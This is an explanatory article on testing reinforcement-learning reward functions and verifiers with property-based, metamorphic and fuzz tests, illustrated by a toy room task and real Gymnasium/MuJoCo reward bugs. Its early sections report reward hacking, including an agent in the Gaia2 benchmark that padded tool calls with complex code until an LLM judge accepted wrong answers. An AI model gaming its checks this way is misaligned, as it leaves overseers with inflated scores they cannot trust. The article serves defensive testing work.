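# Property-based and metamorphic testing of reinforcement learning reward functions

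## Reward programs and the difficulty of checking them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a program called the reward function scores its behavior with a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its later behavior earns higher scores. Like any program, a reward function can contain mistakes. Property-based testing and metamorphic testing are two methods for finding such mistakes automatically. Both run a program on many generated inputs and check the outputs against general rules, so nobody has to work out the correct output for each input by hand. Software engineers developed these methods around 2000 for ordinary software. Testing a reward function differs in an important way, because the agent can learn to exploit the function's mistakes to earn higher scores.

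### Rewards, policies and returns

At each step of a task the agent starts in a state s, takes an action a and arrives in a new state s′. For a walking robot the state might hold the angles and speeds of the joints, and the action the force on each motor. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. One attempt at the task, an episode, leaves behind a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory of T steps gives its return:

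G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so earlier rewards count for more. Training searches for a policy with the highest possible average return. The designer's idea of the task affects that search only through the reward function.

For control tasks, such as moving a robot or steering a vehicle, the reward function usually has the form R(s, a, s′). It takes the old state, the action and the new state, and returns a number for that step. Designers often write it by hand as a sum of terms, such as a bonus for progress and a penalty for wasted energy.

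A language model, by contrast, writes a whole answer, and a program called a verifier checks it and returns a single number, often just 1 or 0. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, classes compilers and test runs as rewards based on deterministic outside checks, separate from rewards that measure similarity to a reference answer and from scores given by a learned model. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The checking code can be less reliable than the word "verifiable" suggests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) points out that a verifier has to parse the output, extract the answer, compare values, and perhaps execute tests and enforce time limits before it returns its number. Any of these steps can contain ordinary programming bugs. For example, a math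 checker that takes the first number in a response will give full marks to a response that mentions the right number first but concludes with a wrong one.

### Why a reward bug grows under training

Training pushes a policy toward triggering bugs that give it unearned reward, because the policy produces the reward function's inputs and the function's outputs shape the policy. Most software bugs do harm in proportion to how often users happen to hit them, since users don't change their habits to trigger faults in a program such as a spreadsheet. But if some odd behavior collects unearned reward once in ten thousand attempts, training makes that behavior a little more likely, which produces more examples to reinforce. The policy doesn't need access to the verifier's source code, since repeated reward feedback is enough, as Ray notes.

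*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, reports that an agent learned to exploit the benchmark's verifier when it was used as a reward function. Part of the verifier was another language model that judged the agent's output. On search tasks, where a successful attempt needs only a single write action, the agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

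Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the mathematics of such a drift. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are in fact wrong. The average reward is then p, whatever q may be, while the probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). Writing ṗ and q̇ for the rates at which the two change during training, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

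p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ

with ṗ above zero. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward wrong ones; the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses overall. Suppose training lifts acceptance from 0.50 to 0.60 while the wrong share climbs from 0.10 to 0.40. The reward curve shows an improvement of a fifth. Correct responses have dropped from 45 percent to 36 percent.

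Two effects change the share of accepted errors in the model. First, accepted errors contribute to each training update in proportion to their share, so a larger share pushes the update harder toward them, other things equal. Second, whatever makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also favor accepted errors over correct responses, or it may work against those errors strongly enough to shrink their share. A reward bug therefore does not necessarily ruin a training run. The analysis is also idealized, because it treats training as a smooth climb and assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response.

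*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a setting where the true reward can be computed exactly and builds seven damaged verifiers, each of which corrupts one stage of the reward calculation. In every replication run, training on one of them yielded less true reward than training on the exact reward, and the loss was statistically significant in most. The paper also cites work arguing that noisy verifiers may be tolerable, and other work showing that systematic errors affect the outcome in ways that the error rate does not predict. This difference matters for testing because a bug rewards the same wrong behavior every time, so an optimizer can learn it, whereas random noise favors no particular behavior. A verifier's 99 percent accuracy on a sample is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once a policy starts to concentrate on the other one percent.

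Monitoring the training log does not expose the problem either. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, responses and verifier labels has the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, so no monitor can tell the two cases apart from that record alone. Information about correctness has to come from elsewhere. Their remedy is an audit that reveals the true label of some of the accepted responses. Another source is a rule about how a sound reward function must behave, which a tester can apply before training begins.

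### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires an input and a way to tell whether the output is right, which is called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a test oracle. A classic example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is easy to check that the route exists, but checking that no shorter one exists could mean listing every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

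Reward functions are especially hard to check because the program itself is often the only complete statement of the intended reward. For example, an agent that moves about a flat square 20 units on a side, with actions of two components between −1 and 1, has about 4 million positions and 40,000 actions when everything is rounded to two decimals. The reward function must therefore assign a number to some 160 billion possible steps. Nobody can write down the right number for every step, and usually nobody can do so with confidence for even one, because the designer has only a general picture of the task ("get there, and don't waste energy") and no independent way to tell whether a given step deserves 9.9 or 9.7.

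Verifiers are hard to check for a different reason. A math problem may have a known answer, but the verifier must judge every string that a model might produce. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) observes that for many tasks, many different outputs are acceptable. Programming tasks sometimes come with a trusted solution. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) counts a task as hackable if the task's tests accept a code change that behaves differently from this reference fix. Tasks without a reference fix can't be checked this way.

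Designers can usually state a fact about the reward values even when they can't supply the values themselves. For example, wasting more energy, all else equal, should never increase the reward. Such facts serve as partial oracles. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. A true fact about the reward gives an oracle that is complete but seldom sound. A failed check means that either the program or the supposed fact is wrong, but a program that passes may still be wrong in ways the fact doesn't cover.

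### Examples, properties, relations and noise

An ordinary, example-based test specifies one input and its expected output, so passing it establishes little about other inputs. In Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019), the software developer David MacIver describes a test for a web application that should let users join a project up to its limit. The test creates a project with a limit of three and adds three people. Although its name is general, it checks only three people with email addresses at the same domain.

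Property-based testing states a general claim about a program and has a computer search for inputs that violate it. The method goes back to *QuickCheck*, a small tool that Claessen and Hughes (2000) built for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes a property as a short function that should return "true" for every valid input, and the tool evaluates it on 100 random inputs. One of their properties states that reversing two joined lists should give the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first. When they deliberately stated it with the order wrong, the tool could refute it on the first attempt, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. The code that produces the random inputs is called the generator. Later tools add shrinking, which reduces a failing input to a simpler one that still fails.

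In their experience, errors were divided about evenly among the generators, the stated properties and the program under test. Errors in the properties are also useful when testing a reward function, since a property that fails on correct code shows that a designer misunderstood what the code rewards. They also warned that many inadequate tests can create a false sense of security.

MacIver (2015), in *Hypothesis 1.0 is out*, announced a Python library that builds on QuickCheck. One of the bugs it found shows how narrow a fault can be. A widely useful property to test in date software is that writing a date out as text and reading it back returns the same date. The Python library dateutil failed this test for five seconds past midnight on January 1 of the year 5, because it swapped the year and the month when the year equaled the seconds. Few users would ever encounter this bug, but if a policy's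 reward depended on it, training would push the policy toward triggering it.

Metamorphic testing compares several outputs with one another. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, started from the observation that testers discard test cases that pass, although these carry information that can be used to build new ones. In their shortest-route example, a tester runs the program for the route from x to y, then for the route from y to x. In a network without one-way links the two lengths must agree, so if they differ the program is wrong, even though nobody knows the true length. The first input is the source case, the second is the follow-up case, and the rule connecting them is a metamorphic relation. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, define such a relation as a necessary property of the intended function over two or more inputs and their outputs. A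 program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong, for example by returning a length of zero for every pair of points. Their review nevertheless credits a very simple relation with uncovering more than 100 faults in two popular C compilers.

In reinforcement learning, tools such as *Gimitest* (2026) apply metamorphic relations to trained policies, but these relations can also be used to test reward functions. *Gaia2* tested its verifier in a similar way. It changed action sequences known to be correct in ways known either to preserve or to destroy their validity, then submitted both versions to the verifier.

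Fuzzing, the crudest of the four methods, feeds a program large amounts of random or mutated input to see whether it fails. Miller, Fredriksen and So got the idea when rain on a telephone line inserted stray characters into a remote session and programs crashed. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), they sent random characters to 88 standard utilities on seven versions of UNIX, and roughly a quarter to a third of the programs crashed or hung on the systems they tested. Later fuzzers use feedback from earlier runs to choose the next inputs. The original study counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung. That oracle is nearly useless for rewards, because a reward function with a serious bug typically runs without an error and returns an ordinary number. Fuzzing a reward function therefore requires another way to judge the output, such as comparing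 it with the output of a stricter implementation of the same check.

### The room example

A small invented reward function makes these methods easier to compare. An agent moves in a square room, 20 by 20, with the goal at the center. Put the goal at (0, 0), so that both coordinates of a position s run from −10 to 10, and let d(s) be the straight-line distance from s to the goal. An action a = (a₁, a₂) has two components between −1 and 1. The environment adds the action to the position, and the walls stop any movement beyond them. The intended reward for a step is

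R(s, a, s′) = 10(d(s) − d(s′)) + B(s′) − 0.1(a₁² + a₂²)

where B(s′) is 100 if s′ lies within 0.5 of the goal, and 0 otherwise. Reaching the goal ends the episode. An episode that never reaches it stops after 1,000 steps.

The first term rewards progress and penalizes retreat at the same rate. The last term is a small penalty for effort. An agent at (8, 0) that takes the action (−1, 0) gets one unit closer and receives a reward of 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. Stepping straight back gives a reward of −10.1. If the agent walks directly to the goal in eight such steps, its return is 80 for progress plus 100 for arrival minus 0.8 for effort, or 179.2. Even from a corner, no trajectory can return more than about 241.

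Unlike most real reward functions, this one has an oracle, which is the formula. A tester can look for bugs using only general rules, then use the formula to find any the rules missed. Four copies of the program each contain a different planted bug.

| Bug | Intended term | Term in the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Effort-sign | −0.1(a₁² + a₂²) | +0.1(a₁² + a₂²) |
| Clipped-progress | 10(d(s) − d(s′)) | 10 · max(0, d(s) − d(s′)) |
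| One-axis | −0.1(a₁² + a₂²) | −0.1a₁² |
| Stray-bonus | none | +100 for every step that ends in a forgotten 0.02 by 0.02 box, without ending the episode |

The effort-sign bug is a one-character error that turns the effort penalty into a reward. This reward is at most 0.2 per step, which is small beside the progress term, but it can add up to 200 over 1,000 steps, twice the bonus for reaching the goal.

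With the clipped-progress bug, the program rewards every move toward the goal but doesn't penalize moves away from it. An agent that shuttles between (8, 0) and (7, 0) receives a reward of 9.8 for each round trip, and 4,900 over a full episode, without ever reaching the goal.

The one-axis bug penalizes effort in the first action component but not the second. This makes the reward wrong for almost every action, but an optimizer can gain very little from it, because the unpenalized effort along the second axis adds no reward.

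By contrast, the program with the stray-bonus bug is wrong only inside a box that lies away from the goal and covers one millionth of the floor. An agent that enters the box and stands still collects 100 per step for the rest of the episode, for a return of nearly 100,000.

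## Properties of a single step or a single episode

The simplest rules about a reward function concern one output at a time. A tester can check them without knowing the correct reward and without a changed copy of the input to compare. Suppose that the reward program in the room example returns its total together with its three parts, which are progress, bonus and effort. Four rules then fit into a few lines of Python, where `assert` stops the test with an error if the statement after it is false:

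```python
def check_step(s, a):
    s2 = move(s, a)
    r, parts = reward(s, a, s2)
    if distance(s2) > 0.5:                     # outside the goal
        assert r <= 10 * sqrt(2)               # range
        assert parts["bonus"] == 0             # bonus only at the goal
    assert reward(s, a, s2) == (r, parts)      # same input, same reward
    assert isclose(r, sum(parts.values()))     # total equals its parts
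```

The generator draws a position and an action at random, and the environment computes the new position. If the generator drew the new position independently, the two positions would sometimes be in opposite corners of the room, and the correct program would fail the range rule on a step that no agent can take.

The range rule also fails when the reward is NaN (not a number), because comparing NaN with either bound gives false. The same-input rule detects rewards that depend on something hidden, such as a counter left over from an earlier episode, or a time limit that cuts off a slow answer only when the machine is busy. The last rule detects terms that are included in the total but missing from the listed parts. It allows a tiny difference between the total and the sum of the parts, because rounding error depends on the order of addition.

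Two more properties need longer runs to test. Each part of the reward should be nonzero somewhere, and an agent that does nothing should receive no reward for success. Most properties are claims about every input, so one counterexample refutes them. The first of these two claims only that some input makes each part nonzero, so a single nonzero value proves it for that part, while a long run of zeros only makes it doubtful.

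### The range rule on the room example

No action moves the agent farther than √2 units, so progress contributes at most 10√2 (about 14.14), and effort only subtracts from that. Checking this bound takes one comparison per step.

The rule passes for every possible input on the clipped-progress program, because clipping negative progress doesn't change the maximum reward. It also passes everywhere on the one-axis program, whose highest reward outside the goal is about 14.04. The effort-sign program has a highest reward of about 14.34, so it can exceed the bound of 14.14, but only with nearly full force on both axes from a position close to one of the room's diagonals. About one random step in 70,000 exceeds it. A tester who instead uses the exact maximum of the intended formula, 13.94, as the bound will see a failure about once in 13,000 steps.

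The stray-bonus program fails the rule by a wide margin whenever a step ends in the forgotten box, because the reward for such a step is at least 85. The rule can therefore catch the bug, but the test needs better inputs than random steps. The box covers a millionth of the floor, so 100 random steps have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in it.

Range rules work much better on the parts of the reward than on the total. The effort part should never be positive, and the effort-sign program breaks this rule almost immediately when tested with random actions. The progress part should sometimes be negative. About half of all random steps lead away from the goal, so 100 random steps without a negative progress value are overwhelming evidence of the clipped-progress bug. The one-axis bug passes both rules, since its effort part is still negative for almost every action.

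### The healthy reward

Gymnasium is a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments. Several of them simulate robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, including Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, says the first versions date from 2016 and that hundreds, if not thousands, of academic papers have used these environments. Version 5 of these environments corrected several errors in the rewards, and a range check on the total reward would have missed all of them.

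The reward for a step, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, is

reward = healthy reward + forward reward − control cost − contact cost

The healthy reward is a fixed 5 points for each step on which the torso is between 1 and 2 meters high. The forward reward is 1.25 times the forward speed, the control cost penalizes large joint torques, and the contact cost penalizes strong external forces, such as those from a hard landing. An episode normally ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, usually because it has fallen. Users can turn this off with the `terminate_when_unhealthy` setting.

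Before version 5, the Hopper program gave the healthy reward on every step, even if the robot was unhealthy. *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020), a blog note, reprints the version 3 source code, in which the error is an *or*. The program gives the healthy reward if the robot is healthy *or* `terminate_when_unhealthy` is on. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page lists only a change in how the environment connects to the simulator for version 4, so the condition presumably stayed the same. When an episode ends at the first unhealthy state, every step before the last is healthy, so only the last step gets a reward it shouldn't.

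MushroomRL, a separate library, has its own version of Ant with the opposite mistake. In MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, the program pays the bonus if the robot is healthy *and* the setting is on. The two errors show up under different settings:

| `terminate_when_unhealthy` | Robot | Intended | Gymnasium's "or" | MushroomRL's "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
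| on (default) | healthy | pays | pays | pays |
| on (default) | unhealthy | pays nothing | **pays** | pays nothing |
| off | healthy | pays | pays | **pays nothing** |
| off | unhealthy | pays nothing | pays nothing | pays nothing |

Gymnasium's bug is therefore visible only with the setting on, and only on the final step of an episode that ends in a fall. A tester might well switch the setting off so that a fallen robot keeps producing unhealthy steps to check, but this would hide the bug. Testing the rule "no bonus on an unhealthy step" finds Gymnasium's error but misses MushroomRL's, which is to give the bonus too seldom. To find both errors, the test has to check that the program gives the bonus exactly when the robot is healthy, and the generator has to vary the setting as well as the state.

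A test can easily reach an unhealthy state by applying random torques, which will soon topple Hopper. Hopper becomes unhealthy when its torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts more than 0.2 radians. The test must keep the last step, which a tester could discard as only an end marker. In Jiminy, another robotics library, the survival reward is 1 on every step except the terminal one.

Older environments may not report the bonus separately. Version 3 of Hopper returned only the position and speed alongside the total reward, so a tester has to calculate the bonus. For one step printed in the blog note, the speed is −0.00988, the control cost is 0.001 and the total reward is 0.98912. Subtracting the forward reward, which here equals the speed, and adding the control cost gives 1, which is Hopper's healthy reward. On a step that ends in a fall, the same calculation should give 0.

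The Farama Foundation says the correction makes learning faster, though its announcement gives no figure. The bug gives at most one undeserved reward per episode, so it probably does the most harm early in training, when episodes are short. An untrained robot that falls after 20 steps receives one undeserved reward in 20, while a trained one that stays up for all 1,000 steps receives none.

### The contact cost

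A cost term that is always zero is harder to notice than a bonus given at the wrong time, because no single step looks wrong. The GitHub user pratikac (2019) reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 of the 111 numbers in Ant's observation were always zero. These numbers are the contact forces, which the program uses to compute the contact cost. As pratikac pointed out, some of them should be nonzero when the ant is standing on the ground. Others in the discussion traced the change to version 2.0 of MuJoCo and found the same fault in Humanoid.

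The fault was still there more than two years later. *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reports a run of 10 million steps with random actions that never produced a nonzero contact force. This test applies the "nonzero somewhere" rule, and the number of steps makes the result convincing. If each step had an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a nonzero force, a run of that length would produce none about once in 22,000 tries. With the older MuJoCo 1.5, a run of a million steps did produce nonzero forces.

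Even in that working version, 30 of the 84 numbers stayed at zero. Some of them can only be zero, because they belong to the fixed world the robot moves in. Requiring every raw number to be nonzero at some point would therefore cause false alarms. The rule works better when applied to the reward, where the whole contact cost should be nonzero at least once.

The missing contact cost was too small for any plausible range check on the total reward to detect its absence. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page defines it as 0.0005 times the sum of the squared forces, after limiting each force to between −1 and 1. Version 5 has 78 force values, so the contact cost can't exceed 0.039 per step, while the control cost can reach 4.

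Participants in the 2019 discussion disagreed about what the fault meant for published results. One argued that comparisons between training methods remained valid if every method ran on the same version, and only comparisons across versions were pointless. Another worried that a method that lost under MuJoCo 2.0 might have won under 1.5. This second concern is hard to dismiss without rerunning the experiments, because the forces were also missing from the robot's observations.

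Version 4 introduced two more problems. In Humanoid, a bug made the contact cost always zero. Ant left the cost out unless users turned on a setting called `use_contact_forces`. The maintainers had chosen that default because training seemed to go worse with contact forces in the observation. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of a later bug report, explains that turning the forces on also subtracted the contact cost from the reward, so the scores with and without them came from different reward functions. In December 2022, a maintainer agreed that the original justification was mistaken. Version 5 always includes the cost, but users can set its weight to zero.

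### The reported parts

Gymnasium returns the parts of the reward in a dictionary called `info`. An error in `info` misleads researchers who read the parts to find out why a robot behaves a certain way, and it weakens any test that relies on those parts. It doesn't change what the robot learns, because training uses only the total.

Version 5 corrected two such errors. In Ant, the entry for the control cost sometimes held the contact cost instead. Elsewhere, the same entry held the control cost before multiplication by its weight. Adding up the parts exposes either error if the sum differs from the total. It can't expose two parts that have swapped labels, since the sum stays the same. A stronger rule recomputes the control cost from the action, which needs no simulator. Each of Gymnasium's reward bugs then has a one-line property that exposes it:

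| Bug | Property | What the generator must vary |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy reward paid to an unhealthy robot | `(healthy_part != 0) == is_healthy(s2)` | States on both sides of the health limits, including the last step; `terminate_when_unhealthy` on and off |
| Contact cost always zero | `any(c != 0 for c in contact_costs)` | Steps with and without ground contact; the simulator version; in version 4 of Ant, `use_contact_forces` |
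| Control cost mislabeled | `isclose(info["reward_ctrl"], -w * sum(a**2))` | Actions; in version 4 of Ant, `use_contact_forces` |
| Control cost unweighted | `isclose(info["reward_ctrl"], -w * sum(a**2))` | Nonzero actions; a weight `w` other than 1 |

The choice of weight matters because weighted and unweighted costs are equal when the weight is 1. All four rows involve a configuration setting, so a generator that varies only states and actions could miss some of these bugs even after a long run.

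Testers can look for such formulas in the documentation, but it has errors too. An older version of the Hopper page defines the forward reward as the position before the action minus the position after it, which contradicts its statement that hopping forward earns a positive reward. The source code subtracts in the opposite order, so a test based on the printed formula would fail correct code. The Humanoid page is ambiguous about the upper limit on the contact cost. Its formula applies a limit of 10 to the squared force before multiplying by a weight of 0.0000005, so the cost could never exceed 0.000005. Its list of settings applies the limit to the cost itself, which would allow a cost of 10. A tester has to find out which the designers meant before writing a range rule.

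### The do-nothing test

An agent that does nothing should not receive a reward for success. The test runs one episode with every action set to zero and checks the return. The equivalent test for a verifier submits an empty answer or an unchanged code base.

In the room example, an idle agent that starts outside the goal should have a return of exactly 0. Three of the faulty programs pass this test from every starting point, because an idle agent makes no effort and no progress. The stray-bonus program fails only if the agent starts inside the box.

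Adding other useless behaviors strengthens the test with little extra work. For example, an agent that starts in a corner and pushes into it with full force never moves. The intended reward is −0.2 per step, for a return of −200. The effort-sign program gives a return of +200, which violates the rule "no positive return without progress" and so reveals the bug even when the program reports only a total.

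The rule needs care when the designer rewards something other than success. The Humanoid receives 5 points per step for staying upright, and would have to move at 4 meters per second to earn as much from its forward reward. If it stood still for a whole episode, it would collect about 5,000 points. The design intends this, so a test that required a return of zero would reject correct code. The test should check only that the forward reward stays near zero.

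A reward function that never rewards success passes the do-nothing test, so testers also need the opposite case, in which an agent completes the task and must receive the reward. In AntMaze, where an ant has to reach a point in a maze, the code used to move the goal before calculating the reward when the task continued after a success. It therefore compared the position of an ant that had just arrived with the goal's new location. One scripted walk to the goal would have been enough to find this bug. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for September 2023 describe the correction, which calculates the reward before moving the goal.

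### What environment checkers test

Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3, a popular collection of training algorithms, each have a function called `check_env` that developers run on a new environment. Both functions mainly check that the environment follows the standard interface. The Farama Foundation's *Env* page describes `step()` as taking an action and returning the next observation, the reward, whether the episode has ended, and extra information in `info`. Both checkers test that the reward is a number and look for invalid or infinite values over a handful of steps. Gymnasium's checker also repeats a step from the same random seed and compares the two rewards.

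All the MuJoCo bugs described above pass the checkers because they produce finite numbers, and the same ones each time. The checkers don't add up the reward's parts, look for a part that is always zero, or compare a bonus with its condition. They would need more information to do most of this, because the standard interface doesn't specify which parts a reward has or when each should apply.

Some libraries let the designer supply a little of that information. CompilerGym is a set of environments for training agents to optimize compiled programs. In its *Source code for compiler_gym.spaces.reward*, a reward object has fields for its range, whether it is deterministic and whether it depends on the machine. Jiminy's reward components also declare whether they are normalized. A checker could use these declarations to generate range and same-input tests automatically. The designer still has to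 write the rule for a bonus by hand, because the condition attached to it is specific to the task.

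## Relations that require the reward to stay the same

The one-axis program in the room example penalizes effort along only one axis. It passes the range rules because none of its rewards looks wrong by itself. The bug shows up when a tester compares two steps that should earn the same reward. If the tester rotates the agent's position, action and new position by 90 degrees around the goal, the intended reward stays the same, but the faulty program's reward usually changes.

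### The steps of a metamorphic test

The test starts from a source case, here a random position and action, and computes its reward. It then transforms the source case into a follow-up case, computes that reward too, and compares the two numbers within a tolerance:

```python
def turn(v):                                           # quarter turn around the goal
    return (-v[1], v[0])

def check_turn(s, a):
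    s2 = move(s, a)
    r, _ = reward(s, a, s2)                            # source case
    r_turned, _ = reward(turn(s), turn(a), turn(s2))   # follow-up case
    assert isclose(r, r_turned, rel_tol=0, abs_tol=1e-9)
```

Chen and colleagues point out that a source case doesn't need to have passed an earlier test, so any input can serve as one, even if nobody has checked its reward. If the relation fails, at least one of the two rewards is wrong, but the test doesn't identify which.

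Rounding error means the test can't require exact equality, but a loose tolerance hides bugs. In the one-axis program, the two rewards differ by 0.1 times the difference between a₁² and a₂², which is at most 0.1. With the tolerance in the code, the test misses the bug for about one random action in ten million. It misses the bug for 3.5 percent of actions with a tolerance of 0.001, 23 percent with 0.01, and all of them with 0.1. Allowing a 1 percent difference can also hide the bug, because a good step toward the goal earns about 10, and 1 percent of that is about 0.1, the largest difference the bug can cause.

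A tolerance doesn't help at the edge of the goal, where a rounding error can change the bonus from 100 to 0. A quarter turn only swaps coordinates and flips a sign, so the transformation itself involves no rounding. For transformations that do round, the generator should leave out steps that end extremely close to the edge.

### Symmetries of a decision process

The rule behind this test follows from the mathematical definition of a symmetry. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of each next state, and the average reward R(s, a) for taking an action in a state. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, define a symmetry as a transformation of states and actions that leaves both the rewards and the probabilities unchanged. If gs is the transformed state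 and ga the transformed action, then for every s, a and s′

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a)

T(gs′ | gs, ga) = T(s′ | s, a)

One example is a cart that balances a pole. If the pole falls to the right, the cart should respond with the mirror image of its response to a pole that falls to the left.

In the room, each action leads to exactly one new position. The equation for T therefore means that if action a takes the agent from s to s′, the turned action takes it from gs to gs′. The equation for R means that these two steps earn the same reward. Together they give the relation that the test checks:

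R(gs, ga, gs′) = R(s, a, s′)

When the environment is random, the definition constrains only the average over possible next states, so a program could break this relation on individual steps and still satisfy the definition. Requiring the relation to hold on every step is stricter, and the designer has to decide whether that requirement is part of the task.

Researchers mostly use symmetry to make learning faster. Ravindran's doctoral thesis, *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), uses symmetries to shrink a decision process. In one grid world, reflecting the map in a diagonal while swapping north with east and south with west leaves the task unchanged, so an agent needs to solve only half of it. Ravindran proves that matching pairs of states and actions have the same value under optimal behavior. A tester starts with a symmetry that the task should have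 and uses the same equations to look for steps where the program breaks it.

The designer has to supply the symmetry, mainly because a search through a faulty reward program would find only the symmetries that program has and would miss the ones it lacks. Finding symmetries is also computationally hard. *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008) proves that it is as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, although existing solvers for that problem do well on average.

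### The one-axis bug

Suppose the agent stands at (3, 4), five units from the goal, and takes the action (−0.6, −0.8), which brings it one unit closer. The table compares this step with its left-right mirror image and with the same step rotated by 90 degrees.

| Step | Position | Action | Intended reward | One-axis program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (3, 4) | (−0.6, −0.8) | 9.9 | 9.964 |
| Mirror image | (−3, 4) | (0.6, −0.8) | 9.9 | 9.964 |
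| Quarter turn | (−4, 3) | (0.8, −0.6) | 9.9 | 9.936 |

Mirroring changes the sign of a₁, but squaring removes the sign, so the faulty penalty stays the same. The quarter turn moves the unpenalized effort onto the axis that the program does penalize, and the reward drops by 0.028. The quarter turn exposes the bug for almost every random action, except those whose two components are equal or nearly equal in magnitude.

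A square room has eight symmetries, counting the one that changes nothing. Only the four that swap the axes (the two quarter turns and the two diagonal reflections) expose the bug. Testing with left-right and up-down reflections, perhaps the most obvious choices, would never reveal it. A program that rewarded the agent for circling the goal counterclockwise would pass under every turn, but any reflection would expose it by reversing the direction of the circle. Testing one quarter turn and one reflection is enough, since combinations of the two produce all eight symmetries.

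The effort-sign and clipped-progress programs pass all of these tests because they are wrong by the same amount in every direction. The stray-bonus program breaks the symmetry, but the test detects this only if one of the two steps ends in the forgotten box, which happens for about two random pairs in a million.

### Moving, rescaling and reordering

Transformations other than rotation and reflection can also leave the reward unchanged. For example, translating both the agent and the goal three units to the right shouldn't change the reward. To test this in the room, the designer must first make the goal's position an input, because the original program fixes it at (0, 0). A program that mistakenly measures distance from the origin instead of the goal gives correct rewards while the goal is at the origin, but the translation test reveals the error when the goal moves. *Leveraging Symmetry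 in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024) notes that rewards for legged robots usually respect the robot's symmetry because they depend on relative distances and errors. Translation tests check whether a program uses only relative positions.

A change of units works similarly. Measuring the room in centimeters multiplies the positions, the actions and the goal's radius by 100, so the designer has to divide the progress weight by 100 and the effort weight by 10,000. Every reward should then be the same as before. If someone forgets to convert the radius, the goal shrinks to a ten-thousandth of its intended area. Angles allow a simpler test. Headings of 350 degrees and −10 degrees are the same direction, so a reward for facing the goal must be the same for both.

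Swapping identical objects shouldn't change the reward. If a robot has to deliver three identical boxes and the program stores their positions in a list, a test can swap two entries and compare the rewards. If a loop stops one entry too early, the program ignores the third box, and swapping a delivered third box with an undelivered first box reveals the error. The generator has to produce states in which some boxes are at the destination and others are not, because swapping boxes with the same status changes nothing. If the actions refer to boxes by number, the test must also update those numbers. Ravindran treats interchangeable objects as a symmetry, like reflection and rotation.

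### When a symmetry is false

All of these tests raise a false alarm if the intended task lacks the assumed symmetry. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) argues that real environments almost never have perfect symmetry. The physics, the limits of the motors or the design of the reward break it, often only in some places.

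Gravity limits which transformations should leave the reward unchanged. *Breaking Symmetries Leads to Diverse Quadrupedal Gaits* (2023) explains that a robot floating in space without gravity could turn or move in any direction and face an equivalent situation, but weight and contact with the ground remove this equivalence. The symmetry of a robot's body can therefore mislead a tester. *Morphological Symmetries in Robotics* (2024) lists three reflections for the four-legged Mini Cheetah, one of which swaps up and down. A reward for staying upright ought to change under that reflection. Similarly, raising the Humanoid by 5 meters takes its torso out of the healthy range, so the program correctly stops giving the healthy reward.

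Some rewards depend on direction by design, so a correct program can fail a test that rotates the robot and expects the same reward. The Humanoid's forward reward, for example, depends on speed in a fixed direction, so rotating the robot and its motion by 180 degrees makes a positive forward reward negative. The designer can remove the rotation test, or make the target direction an input and rotate it with the robot. The second option is better because it keeps a test that can still find bugs.

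A lopsided body can make a mirror test fail even when the reward function is correct. *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* attributes the left-right symmetry of its two robots to their evenly distributed mass and matching limbs. If one of them carried a heavy arm on its left side, the mirrored action would no longer lead to the mirrored state. A test that reran the simulator from the mirrored starting state would then report a difference. The code above avoids this by transforming the recorded new state. However, the code would still raise a false alarm if the designer had purposely set a higher penalty for effort in the left motors.

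Chang and colleagues illustrate a local failure with an agent that has to reach a goal near an obstacle. The state includes only the agent and the goal, so rotating it by 90 degrees doesn't move the obstacle. The rotated action still works from some positions, but from others the agent runs into the obstacle. A tester can add the obstacle to the state or exclude the steps it affects. Excluding steps is risky because a legitimate exception in one corner of the room produces the same pattern of failures as a bonus added there by mistake, so someone has to inspect the failing steps before excluding them.

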